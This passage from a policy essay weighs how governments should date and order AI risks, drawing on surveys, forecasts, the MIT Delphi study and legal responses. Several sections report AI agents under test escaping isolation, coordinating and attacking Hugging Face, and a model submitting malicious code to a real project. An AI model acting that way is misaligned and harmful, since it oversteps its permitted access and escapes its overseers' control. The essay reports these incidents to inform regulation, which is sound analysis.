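Kurbalija's only mid-term issue is that a few large companies could come to control AI knowledge as they now control people's data. Iluobe and Selvan put the concentration of AI-enabled power in their far group, but they also cite research finding that a small set of institutions already dominates work on the most capable models. AlgorithmWatch, which published Loi and colleagues' paper, includes imbalances of power between companies, governments and communities in its current work. All three placements are defensible, because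 the process has started and its worst effects may be some way off. Work on the issue can start now because, as Kurbalija notes, some of the tools for addressing it already exist, namely antitrust, data protection and intellectual property law.

This issue is also the only one in the table with a date. Five to ten years from November 2023 is late 2028 to late 2033, and by December 2026 the start of that period was less than two years away. In early 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested looking five to ten years ahead, so their "medium term" began in 2025. Anyone who copies an entry from an older agenda should first convert its band into calendar years. If the author gave no dates, as with Rus, someone has to make a new estimate.

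### What the World Economic Forum's rankings measure

The World Economic Forum's figures look like the most objective in the table because they come from over a thousand people rather than one or two authors. The Forum received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and used 1,302 after removing duplicates and those completed in under two minutes. Of these respondents, 1,105 scored the severity of at least one risk, from 1 (low) to 7 (high), over two years or ten. The Forum ranked the 33 risks by average score. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise in rank of any risk.

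A risk's rank depends on how the other risks score. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar measures as weapons, ranked first over the two-year horizon but 19th over the ten-year horizon, which moved other risks up. Biodiversity loss climbed 24 places, one fewer than AI, yet its average score worsened more than any other risk's. AI's score also rose by one of the larger amounts, so its climb reflects a real change, but "from 30th to fifth" makes that change look more exceptional than it was.

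AI ranked 30th for the next two years, but eighth when respondents had to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Only 4 percent, or about 50 people, picked AI. The rankings can differ this much because the first averages everyone's scores, while the second counts only first choices. Suppose one respondent in ten scores AI at 7 and the others score it at 3. AI's average is 3.4, below a risk that everyone scores at 4. But if that one respondent in ten also picks AI as the likeliest crisis, AI may rank higher than the other risk on the second question, since a risk that everyone finds moderately worrying may be nobody's first choice.

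The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents gave AI a low two-year score because they saw its risks as still relatively distant, or as part of more current risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. Respondents weren't asked to explain their severity scores, so this is the Forum's interpretation. The two explanations would lead to different agendas. If respondents thought AI's harms were distant, the score somewhat supports treating AI as a later issue. If they counted those harms under misinformation, which ranked second over two years, or cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth, many of them may think AI is already doing serious damage. A survey could distinguish between these explanations by asking separately about AI-generated misinformation, AI-assisted hacking and loss of control.

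The respondents are not a cross-section of the world either. Of them, 38 percent came from business and 10 percent from government, and about 37 percent lived in Europe and under 6 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Their answers are also more than a year old, which is a long time for AI. The rankings are useful for learning how senior people in many fields divided their worries in late 2025, but they are poor evidence of when any particular harm will arrive.

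### What the authors conclude about order

Kurbalija comes closest to complaining about priorities, objecting to an "oversized focus" on the risks of future AI. Kurbalija says that the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the summit, dwelt on long-term risks, mentioned short-term ones in passing and left out the medium term. Kurbalija asks governments to address all three bands rather than put near-term issues first, using existing regulation for the familiar risks and borrowing scenario-building and the precautionary principle from climate policy for the unfamiliar ones. In terms of the three versions of the near-term-first claim, this is at most an argument for giving near-term and mid-term issues a larger share of attention than they had in November 2023.

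The essay's labels are slightly stronger than its conclusion. Kurbalija calls extinction an "unknown unknown", which usually means a risk that nobody has thought of. But people had been writing about extinction from AI for years when the essay appeared, so it is a known unknown, like the AI monopolies in Kurbalija's middle band. The difference matters because people can at least study extinction from AI, whereas they could not plan for a danger that nobody had imagined.

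An author's aims also affect how many issues each band contains. Kurbalija's essay has six entries in the near band and one in each of the others, which suits an argument that present risks were getting too little notice. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted to persuade two groups of researchers that their concerns were connected, and did not claim that either set should come first. Listing job loss as a long-term issue helped their case, because people worried about present harms would recognise it. These aims don't make the placements wrong, but they are a reason not to treat the number of entries in a band as a measure of its importance.

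AlgorithmWatch accepts issues in every band but works almost entirely on present ones. Loi and colleagues object only to making AGI the sole focus, but the projects they list are methods for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, investigations of data centres and of the conditions of workers who train AI, and tests of chatbots during elections in Germany and Switzerland. Those tests found that safeguards against misinformation did not properly protect regional candidates. Loi and colleagues hold that no number of future lives can outweigh a violation of a person's basic rights. Someone with that view could agree with a futurist about when all the issues will arrive and still choose to work on them in a different order.

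What a group works on is also distinct from what it wants governments to do. A small organisation with expertise in discrimination has good reason to work only on that and leave the control of advanced AI to others, but a government can't leave an issue to others in the same way. AlgorithmWatch does not separate its own focus from what it recommends to others, because its paper is also advice about where public attention should go.

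### States that do not build frontier AI

Iluobe and Selvan designed their scheme for governments that mostly use AI built elsewhere. They define proximate risks as near-term, relatively tractable risks from existing systems, and structural risks as longer-term, harder ones that may arise as AI becomes more capable. They acknowledge that these definitions mix several measures, and cite Prunkl and Whittlestone's warning against doing so. They say neither group is more important.

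Their split between proximate and structural risks also raises the question of who can act. A national parliament can address most proximate risks by regulating platforms or making firms cooperate, but it cannot deal with structural risks alone. Ghana can pass a law on faked audio in election campaigns, but it has no authority over how a company in California trains its next model. For such a government, whether it can act on an issue may matter more than how many years away the issue is.

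The two researchers read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from ten African states and the African Union, from 2023 to 2026, and the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated each strategy by hand. All fourteen put a high emphasis on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's got the top rating for safety, and six, including those of Egypt, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, got the lowest. Leaders' public statements were sometimes less cautious than the strategies. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium to high on safety, but its public statements rated low, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

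Iluobe and Selvan found that when governments did discuss risks, they concentrated overwhelmingly on proximate ones. This finding rests more on their reading than on their ratings, which give each country a single safety level and do not separate proximate from structural risks. It also depends on how the two are distinguished. Kenya's strategy names "platform power" as a challenge, which looks like concentrated power, a risk the paper defines as structural. The broad finding is still believable, but the paper's conclusion that structural risks get "no attention at all" is stronger than its evidence supports.

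One explanation is that poorer states are setting priorities sensibly. In the World Economic Forum's separate survey of business leaders, those in Côte d'Ivoire named unemployment and lack of economic opportunity as the biggest threat to their country over the next two years, and those in Egypt named inflation. Compared with these problems, AI safety can look like a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree, but they reply that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already present in Africa, and that dependence on foreign technology is already growing. They also argue that large technology firms help decide which issues governments prioritize.

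They recommend that African governments:

- pay more attention to safety in general and to structural risks in particular;
- stop letting the wish to catch up economically dominate AI policy;
- take part in international forums on AI safety while a small number of countries are still writing the rules.

Their main reason is that infrastructure, standards and relationships with suppliers are hard to reverse once in place. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Research they cite found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ.

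Under the recommendation, these states have less need to choose between near-term and long-term issues, since an electoral commission can work on deepfakes while diplomats attend the forums. But a small country may still have to choose, because both may depend on the same few technical experts. It is also uncertain how much influence a state without a frontier developer would gain by attending. Such a state would have most to offer where the countries that build the models lack knowledge, for instance by testing whether a model's safeguards still work in Hausa or Amharic.

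## Estimating when an issue will arrive

Planners can use past incidents, expert surveys, or forecasts of what AI will be able to do to estimate when an issue will arrive.

Incidents are the firmest evidence of when an issue arrives. Altered audio circulated in Kenya's 2022 elections, so the electoral commission there doesn't need to forecast when fakes will become an issue. But incidents tend to be recorded late, because someone has to notice the harm, trace it to AI and report it. Someone wrongly turned down by a lending program is less likely to complain than someone arrested after a false face match, because they may never learn why they were rejected. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that an issue is years away, and waiting for an incident is a poor method when the first one could be a disaster.

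Surveys can estimate when an issue will arrive even if it has produced no incidents. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Someone might answer 10 percent by 2032, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2090. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves into one. Both steps need judgement, partly because many curves can fit three points. The wording of the question matters even more. In the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. The two milestones sound similar, so a labour ministry could cite the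 same survey for either date.

To forecast from capabilities, the forecaster picks a measure of AI ability, fits a trend to it, decides what level would raise the issue, and reads off the date when the trend reaches that level. One popular measure is the time horizon published by METR, an independent evaluator. It is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. Suppose the horizon is four hours and doubles every six months. An issue that arises at 32 hours is then 18 months away, and one that arises at about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is four and a half years away. The three-year difference comes entirely from the threshold, which the forecaster has to guess.

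Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead previously used time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers, which is closer to what they want to predict.

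### Why a range is more useful than a date

All of these methods produce a spread of possible dates, but people tend to repeat only one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario of rapid progress to superhuman AI, and many readers took its title as a prediction. The group later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year can be earlier than its median. If someone gives 2027 a 15 percent chance, 2028 a 12 percent chance and every later year a bit less, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is later and there is an 85 percent chance that the event doesn't happen in 2027.

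Headlines tend to give the earliest date in a forecast's range. According to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That wording would be accurate for any forecast that gave next year even a small probability.

The start-by date, the latest that work can begin and still finish in time, depends more on the early part of a forecast's range than on the middle. For example, two forecasts might have the same median, 2036, but one puts 90 percent of its probability between 2034 and 2038, while the other puts 20 percent before 2029 and 20 percent after 2055. An agency that needs three years to set up a testing programme can safely wait a while under the first forecast. Under the second, there is a one-in-five chance that the issue arrives before the programme is ready, even if the agency starts today. An official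 who looked only at the median would miss this difference.

A very wide range can justify almost any decision, and ministers prefer a single date. A workable compromise is to record, for each issue, a written description of the milestone that would count as its arrival and the years by which the chance of having reached it is 10, 50 and 90 percent.

### The MIT Delphi study

Researchers can ask how likely something is to happen within a fixed period, instead of asking when it will happen. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this for 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveying 272 experts in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants take an anonymous survey over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed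 all of them.

For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause in the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they would make cost-effective efforts.

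The panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the five risks with the highest expected severity, plus misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's).

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
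| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Mitigation lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five stayed above 10 percent: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). No risk fell below 5 percent. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a plain-language summary, adds that most established risk management frameworks would classify a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

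These numbers look less startling given the study's definition of catastrophe, which is much broader than extinction. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in damage, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A hundred billion dollars is about a thousandth of the world economy's annual output, so a bad enough run of online fraud could qualify without anyone dying. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030.

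The study also didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding up the 24 figures wouldn't give it, because one event might count under several headings.

The panel is another reason for caution. Its members know AI risks but have no proven record of forecasting, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than do superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Some members volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Members rated only their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. The averages also hide sharp disagreement about the worst outcomes. If one expert in five says 80 percent and the others say 5 percent, the average is 20 percent, which none of them said. Each participant also had to imagine what "pragmatic" measures would be,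 so the second column does not describe any particular policy.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a different panel of 29 European policymakers, academics and others in mid-2024. Several said they were more concerned about near- and mid-term risks to society than about extinction. In the first round, 18 percent of the 22 respondents, or about four people, expected the risks over the next two decades to be extreme.

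The MIT study is still useful for sorting issues because it estimates risks from every band over the same five years. Its panel thought misalignment somewhat more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe by 2030, although published agendas usually list misaligned systems as long-term and false information as near-term. Halving the panel's figure to allow for doubts about it would still leave about an 8 percent chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, which makes it hard to justify leaving the issue in a band that starts in the 2030s. The study doesn't estimate when within the five years a harm would occur, or how much of the risk lies after 2030.

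### How far the forecasts have moved

Experts' overall forecasts changed little for some years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey. Among people who answered both surveys, the combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. But between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey, the date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

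The AI Futures Project, the small research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes revisions to its forecasts. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 percent. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the dates moved only slightly earlier.

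The large change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had just estimated that Anthropic, a leading developer, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 percent.

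All of these forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, gave this only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

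Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave fairly similar median dates for the AI researcher, from February 2027 to mid-2028. But the methods share some data, and METR's report on one company was the biggest single influence on the new forecast. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

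The forecast is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much. If governments agreed on a slowdown in 2027 and no such AI appeared that year, the forecast would not have been wrong. An agency that cites the date should include this condition.

Other forecasters remain far apart. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI when the supply of chips stays fixed. Kokotajlo expects automated research to speed up progress a great deal, whereas Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this feedback would run for long. Erdil's median date for full automation, a different and probably more demanding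 milestone, is 2040. Earlier in November, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave the most alarming estimate of the group, a one-in-three chance, on the current trajectory, of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected many such revisions and also found many sceptics. Most of these revisions were reactions to the METR report, so ten people bringing their dates forward in the same fortnight should count for much less than ten independent estimates.

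The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities matters less for planning than it seems to. Both thought the situation called for a serious plan, and they agreed that the gap wasn't huge. A regulator who accepted Erdil's 20 percent would still have to prepare for very capable AI within about two years, and for the more likely case that it takes much longer. The disagreement would matter more for a step with serious downsides that is worth taking only if such AI is close, such as pausing development, which Erdil thinks it is too early to do.

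### How well past forecasts did

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everybody had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

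Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI had already scored 94 percent by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

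Some forecasts were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. So people can forecast one benchmark accurately over a short period and still be wrong about the one a security agency would care about most.

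An older and larger exercise, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, showed the same bias. It had 169 participants, a mix of experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored their forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, weapons and disease, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't clearly beat the formula.

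In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought catastrophe was by 2100. So far, then, an agency can't use track records to decide who is right about the distant risks, though it can use them to choose its sources for 2028.

The underestimates were mostly about what AI can do and what AI companies earn, so they don't justify moving every date earlier. Todd notes that most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. How fast the rest of the economy changes also depends on employers, customers, courts and unions.

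### Issues that changed band

AI agents acting outside their operators' control have become a nearer-term issue. Around 2020, most agendas treated AI beyond human control as a long-term issue. Parson and colleagues' 2019 scheme reserved its far band for AI that sets its own direction.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. In another test that month, run by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies,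 and called the impact minimal.

These were limited episodes during testing or company use, a long way from machines that people can no longer stop, and they don't show when such machines will arrive. An agenda from 2020 that listed "loss of control" as one issue should now list it as two. The first is agents that break out of their restrictions, a near-term issue that regulators can address with rules on testing and incident reporting. The second is a lasting loss of control, of which there have been no incidents. Its date has to be estimated from forecasts, and the forecast dates have also moved closer.

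The best-known error in the other direction is a forecast about radiology. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they could within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, marks this one as missed. Bolt's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong about jobs. A health ministry that had followed his advice would have run short of radiologists, which is worse than training too many.

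The website has settled only five forecasts and picks the most attention-grabbing ones, so its score of one hit in five is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Still, the radiology case fits Todd's finding about the economy. Hinton treated AI's ability to read scans as if it determined when radiologists would be replaced. Andrew Ng predicted the same year that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years, but no large effect on employment came that soon. Some agendas have thus kept job loss in the near-term band for a decade, though it has not yet happened on a large scale. It still isn't safe to move the issue to the far band, because an AI able to do nearly all office work would be a different cause of job loss from the software of 2016.

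### When to redate

For issues that depend mainly on what AI can do, a check every quarter seems about right, and the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its own forecasts that often. Forecasts can change substantially within a year. In January 2026, Kokotajlo expected automated coding in late 2029. By November, he expected AI to replace the human researchers as well in 2027. An agency that adopted his January dates and revised its agenda once a year would have spent November and December planning around the old forecast. Issues that depend on how quickly firms, courts or the public change, such as privacy norms, move slowly enough for a yearly check.

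One official could do a quarterly check by comparing the three recorded years for each issue with the latest surveys and forecasts and noting what has changed. Reassigning staff every quarter would be wasteful, especially since forecasts move both earlier and later, so the agency should change its work only when the new dates affect what it should be doing now.

Repeated forecasts are easier to compare when the same kind of people answer the same question each time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey that does this with AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Readers found an error in how the institute had framed one question, and the institute corrected its report. If the wording had changed between rounds without anyone noticing, the difference in answers could have been mistaken for a change of opinion.

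Some events should prompt a new estimate without waiting for the next check:

- a documented incident of a kind that the agenda places in a later band;
- a result that forecasters had thought very unlikely, as with the speed-up that METR reported;
- a law, treaty or pause that changes the conditions behind a forecast;
- a test that models have nearly maxed out, since its trend line can no longer date anything.

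Some of these can also serve as triggers for measures agreed beforehand. Another trigger should be an expected date that passes without the issue appearing. Agencies will probably miss this one most often, because a danger that doesn't arrive on time makes no news. Somebody has to go back to the old agenda, find the issues that were expected by now, and check whether they are late, milder than people feared, or already here and unreported.

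## Reasons to take near-term issues first

Predicting when each issue will arrive doesn't settle which to work on first. People who favour starting with near-term issues give five main reasons. They argue that present harms are well understood and fixable, that the people who suffer them are owed help now, and that regulators learn by dealing with these harms. They also argue that talk of distant AI lets firms and officials avoid responsibility, and that neglected harms can build up into a catastrophe. Most want work on near-term issues to start earlier or get a larger share of attention, but few want governments to work only on those issues.

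### Certainty and tractability

In a 2017 law review essay on AI policy, Calo thought the strongest argument against focusing too much on an AI apocalypse was that it might draw attention away from problems that already existed. Companies could infer private facts from people's public habits, a handful of firms held most of the data, defendants struggled to challenge the software that scored their risk, and automation threatened the income tax.

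Calo also thought that some existing law could cope with new technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices, a standard Calo called "largely neutral as to technology". For example, the ban applies to lies about software as well as lies about ordinary goods like soap.

This is a good reason to start on present harms at once, though not necessarily to give them a larger share. Even a certain harm can be hard to fix. US courts had traditionally held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public, a view that offers little protection against cameras that can identify everyone on a street. Calo expected citizens to have "next to no ability to resist or reform surveillance".

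The opportunity cost argument also depended on dangerous AI being far off. Calo wrote that AI posed no existential threat "in anything like the foreseeable future", and said the mainstream view put machines that could intend harm hundreds of years away, but accepted that a remote chance of catastrophe deserved some attention. Far fewer forecasters would now accept that timeline. Even Ege Erdil, who is relatively cautious, doesn't rule out superhuman AI before 2029. The opportunity cost is still real, but it now applies in both directions, since an official who spends the year on AI in lending can't spend it on the control of advanced AI.

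*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) bases the argument on evidence instead of dates. I.J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, but sixty years later nobody had seen an AI improve itself recursively or work strategically against its makers, while job losses and concentrated power were visible. The essay concludes that people should lower their estimate of the probability of near-term catastrophe and govern the harms they can already demonstrate.

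The fact that something hasn't happened is evidence that it won't only if it could have happened by now, and for most of those sixty years no computer was close to being able to improve itself. Since December 2025, OpenAI's agents have also attacked Hugging Face, and METR has reported that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic. Neither is a full example of what the essay said was missing, because the agents were not trying to seize power and people still run Anthropic's research. But anyone who lowered their estimate because there were no such signs should now raise it somewhat.

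Loi and colleagues object to the estimates themselves. They distinguish a frequency, such as how often a coin lands heads over many tosses, from an expert's personal judgement about something that has never happened. Polling a hundred experts doesn't turn their judgements into a frequency. They are right, and this is a good reason to doubt that a probability is 17 percent rather than 10 or 25. But an agency that assigns nobody to a risk is also making a judgement about its probability, without writing it down.

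A bolder argument is that fixing present problems will also deal with the distant ones. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* holds that a rogue superintelligence would have to get past several natural checkpoints, so researchers could reduce the risk by working on tangible problems, without making extinction a global priority. If true, this would come close to justifying work on near-term issues alone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers a related claim, that AI is dangerous only because of human failings such as carelessness, so correcting those failings is enough. It replies that someone may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most, that people may be unable to correct them well enough, and that with superintelligence they may get only one attempt.

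The more moderate position, which gives near-term issues priority only temporarily, is easier to defend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommends spending "the bulk of" time and energy on urgent risks "for the time being". It also says that measures against the existential risk will become necessary as AI approaches human-level generality. The forecasts of November 2026 suggest that AI may be close to that point.

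### Justice

Suppose a lending program wrongly turns someone down, and the regulator says it will hear their complaint once it has dealt with superintelligence. The delay is arguably a second wrong. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this "deferred justice", in which equity has to wait until speculative future risks have been neutralised. They are describing other people's criticism of AI safety research and don't take a side on it.

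Putting off near-term issues would often delay help for the people who have already waited longest for it. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) write in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* that a lack of regulation most affects historically disadvantaged and marginalised groups, especially people who belong to several of them. They expect much of this harm to fall in the global South, in countries that buy AI systems but have little say in their design.

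Loi and colleagues give the argument a philosophical basis. They object that longtermists, who think the far future should dominate decisions made now, can multiply even a 1 percent chance of affecting it by an almost unlimited number of future people, so that no present harm can outweigh the result. They instead treat rights as side-constraints, an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A side-constraint limits what someone may do in pursuit of a goal, and is not another goal to weigh against the others. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs.

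However, side-constraints mainly restrict what people do themselves. If a police force uses software that leads to wrongful arrests, the constraint requires the force to stop, whatever its other priorities. Stopping takes a decision and very little money. When a private bank discriminates, the bank is violating the applicant's right. The state still has a duty to protect the applicant, but doing so takes staff and money, and the state has other people to protect as well. The argument from rights is therefore strongest against harms that governments cause with their own systems, and much less useful for dividing up a regulator's budget.

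The contrast between present victims and hypothetical future people also weakens as the expected date of a catastrophe moves closer. Almost everyone whom a catastrophe in 2030 would kill is alive today and has the same rights as a rejected loan applicant. Nobody can identify these victims in advance, but that is also true of the applicants who will be rejected next year.

Justice is still a strong reason to start on present harms without delay and to guarantee that work a minimum number of staff, whatever the forecasts, but it doesn't show that the agency should assign all its staff to it.

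### Learning from present problems

In May 2023, AI company leaders and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They asked why anyone should trust society to handle the risks of future AI if it wouldn't do the hard work of handling existing ones.

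Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) ask a similar question about surveillance in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, citing research which found that even democracies with strong oversight often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. If such countries can't meet their own standards for current systems, they seem unlikely to manage more powerful ones.

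Working on near-term issues could teach regulators how to oversee advanced AI. To audit lending software, a regulator has to hire people who can examine a model, obtain the legal power to demand documents, decide what counts as a failure, and find out which penalties change a company's behaviour. It would need all of this to oversee advanced AI too. Calo warned that a government without its own experts must either rely on the self-interested word of companies or become paralysed. Near-term harms also happen often, and many can be put right, so a regulator can notice a mistake and write a better rule, which it might not have the chance to do after a catastrophe.

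If working on near-term issues prepares regulators for later ones, near-term issues should come first. But the preparation is only useful if it is finished before the later issues arrive, and regulators don't control when that happens. Some near-term issues are also better preparation than others. Investigating a cyberattack by an AI agent is good practice for overseeing more capable agents, whereas settling who owns the copyright in an AI-generated picture probably isn't.

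### Consumer law and the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the argument, because American authorities responded with laws written for much more ordinary harms.

One of these was the FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive conduct, the same standard Calo had praised. Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from AI companies about recent safety incidents. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the FTC was investigating possible consumer protection violations and reportedly also wanted documents on safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

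California went further. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that:

- OpenAI deliberately removes or leaves out safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models;
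- it told the public that it kept these tests under strict control and constant oversight;
- in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment;
- it learned of the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The two authorities could therefore at least open cases under the old laws, without waiting for a legislature to define an AI agent, and both acted within months. This is the best evidence here for the learning argument, though it has several limits.

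A law against deception punishes false statements, not dangerous experiments. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. A company that made no promises about its testing would be harder to sue for deception. The nuisance claim addresses the danger itself, but the suit is only weeks old and nobody knows whether the court will accept it. Both authorities also acted after the attack. An injunction could make future tests safer, but enforcement of this kind would do little against a first incident that was irreversible.

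Getting information was also difficult. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. Contrary to what the learning argument predicts, some of the relevant expertise came from METR, whose staff had been preparing for dangerous AI.

The case is also better evidence about broad rules than about learning. The FTC's standard is much older than modern AI, so its usefulness in 2026 doesn't show that officials had learned anything from earlier biased software. A better test would compare investigators who had worked on earlier AI cases with investigators who hadn't. A rule this broad can also be applied to whatever an agency's leaders care about that year, which may not include catastrophic risk. The FTC has also proposed applying its standard to companies that distort their chatbots' answers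 for undisclosed ideological ends.

An official who wants today's work to be useful later should still prefer general powers, such as the power to demand incident reports from any AI developer, to a rule that covers only credit scoring.

### Accountability

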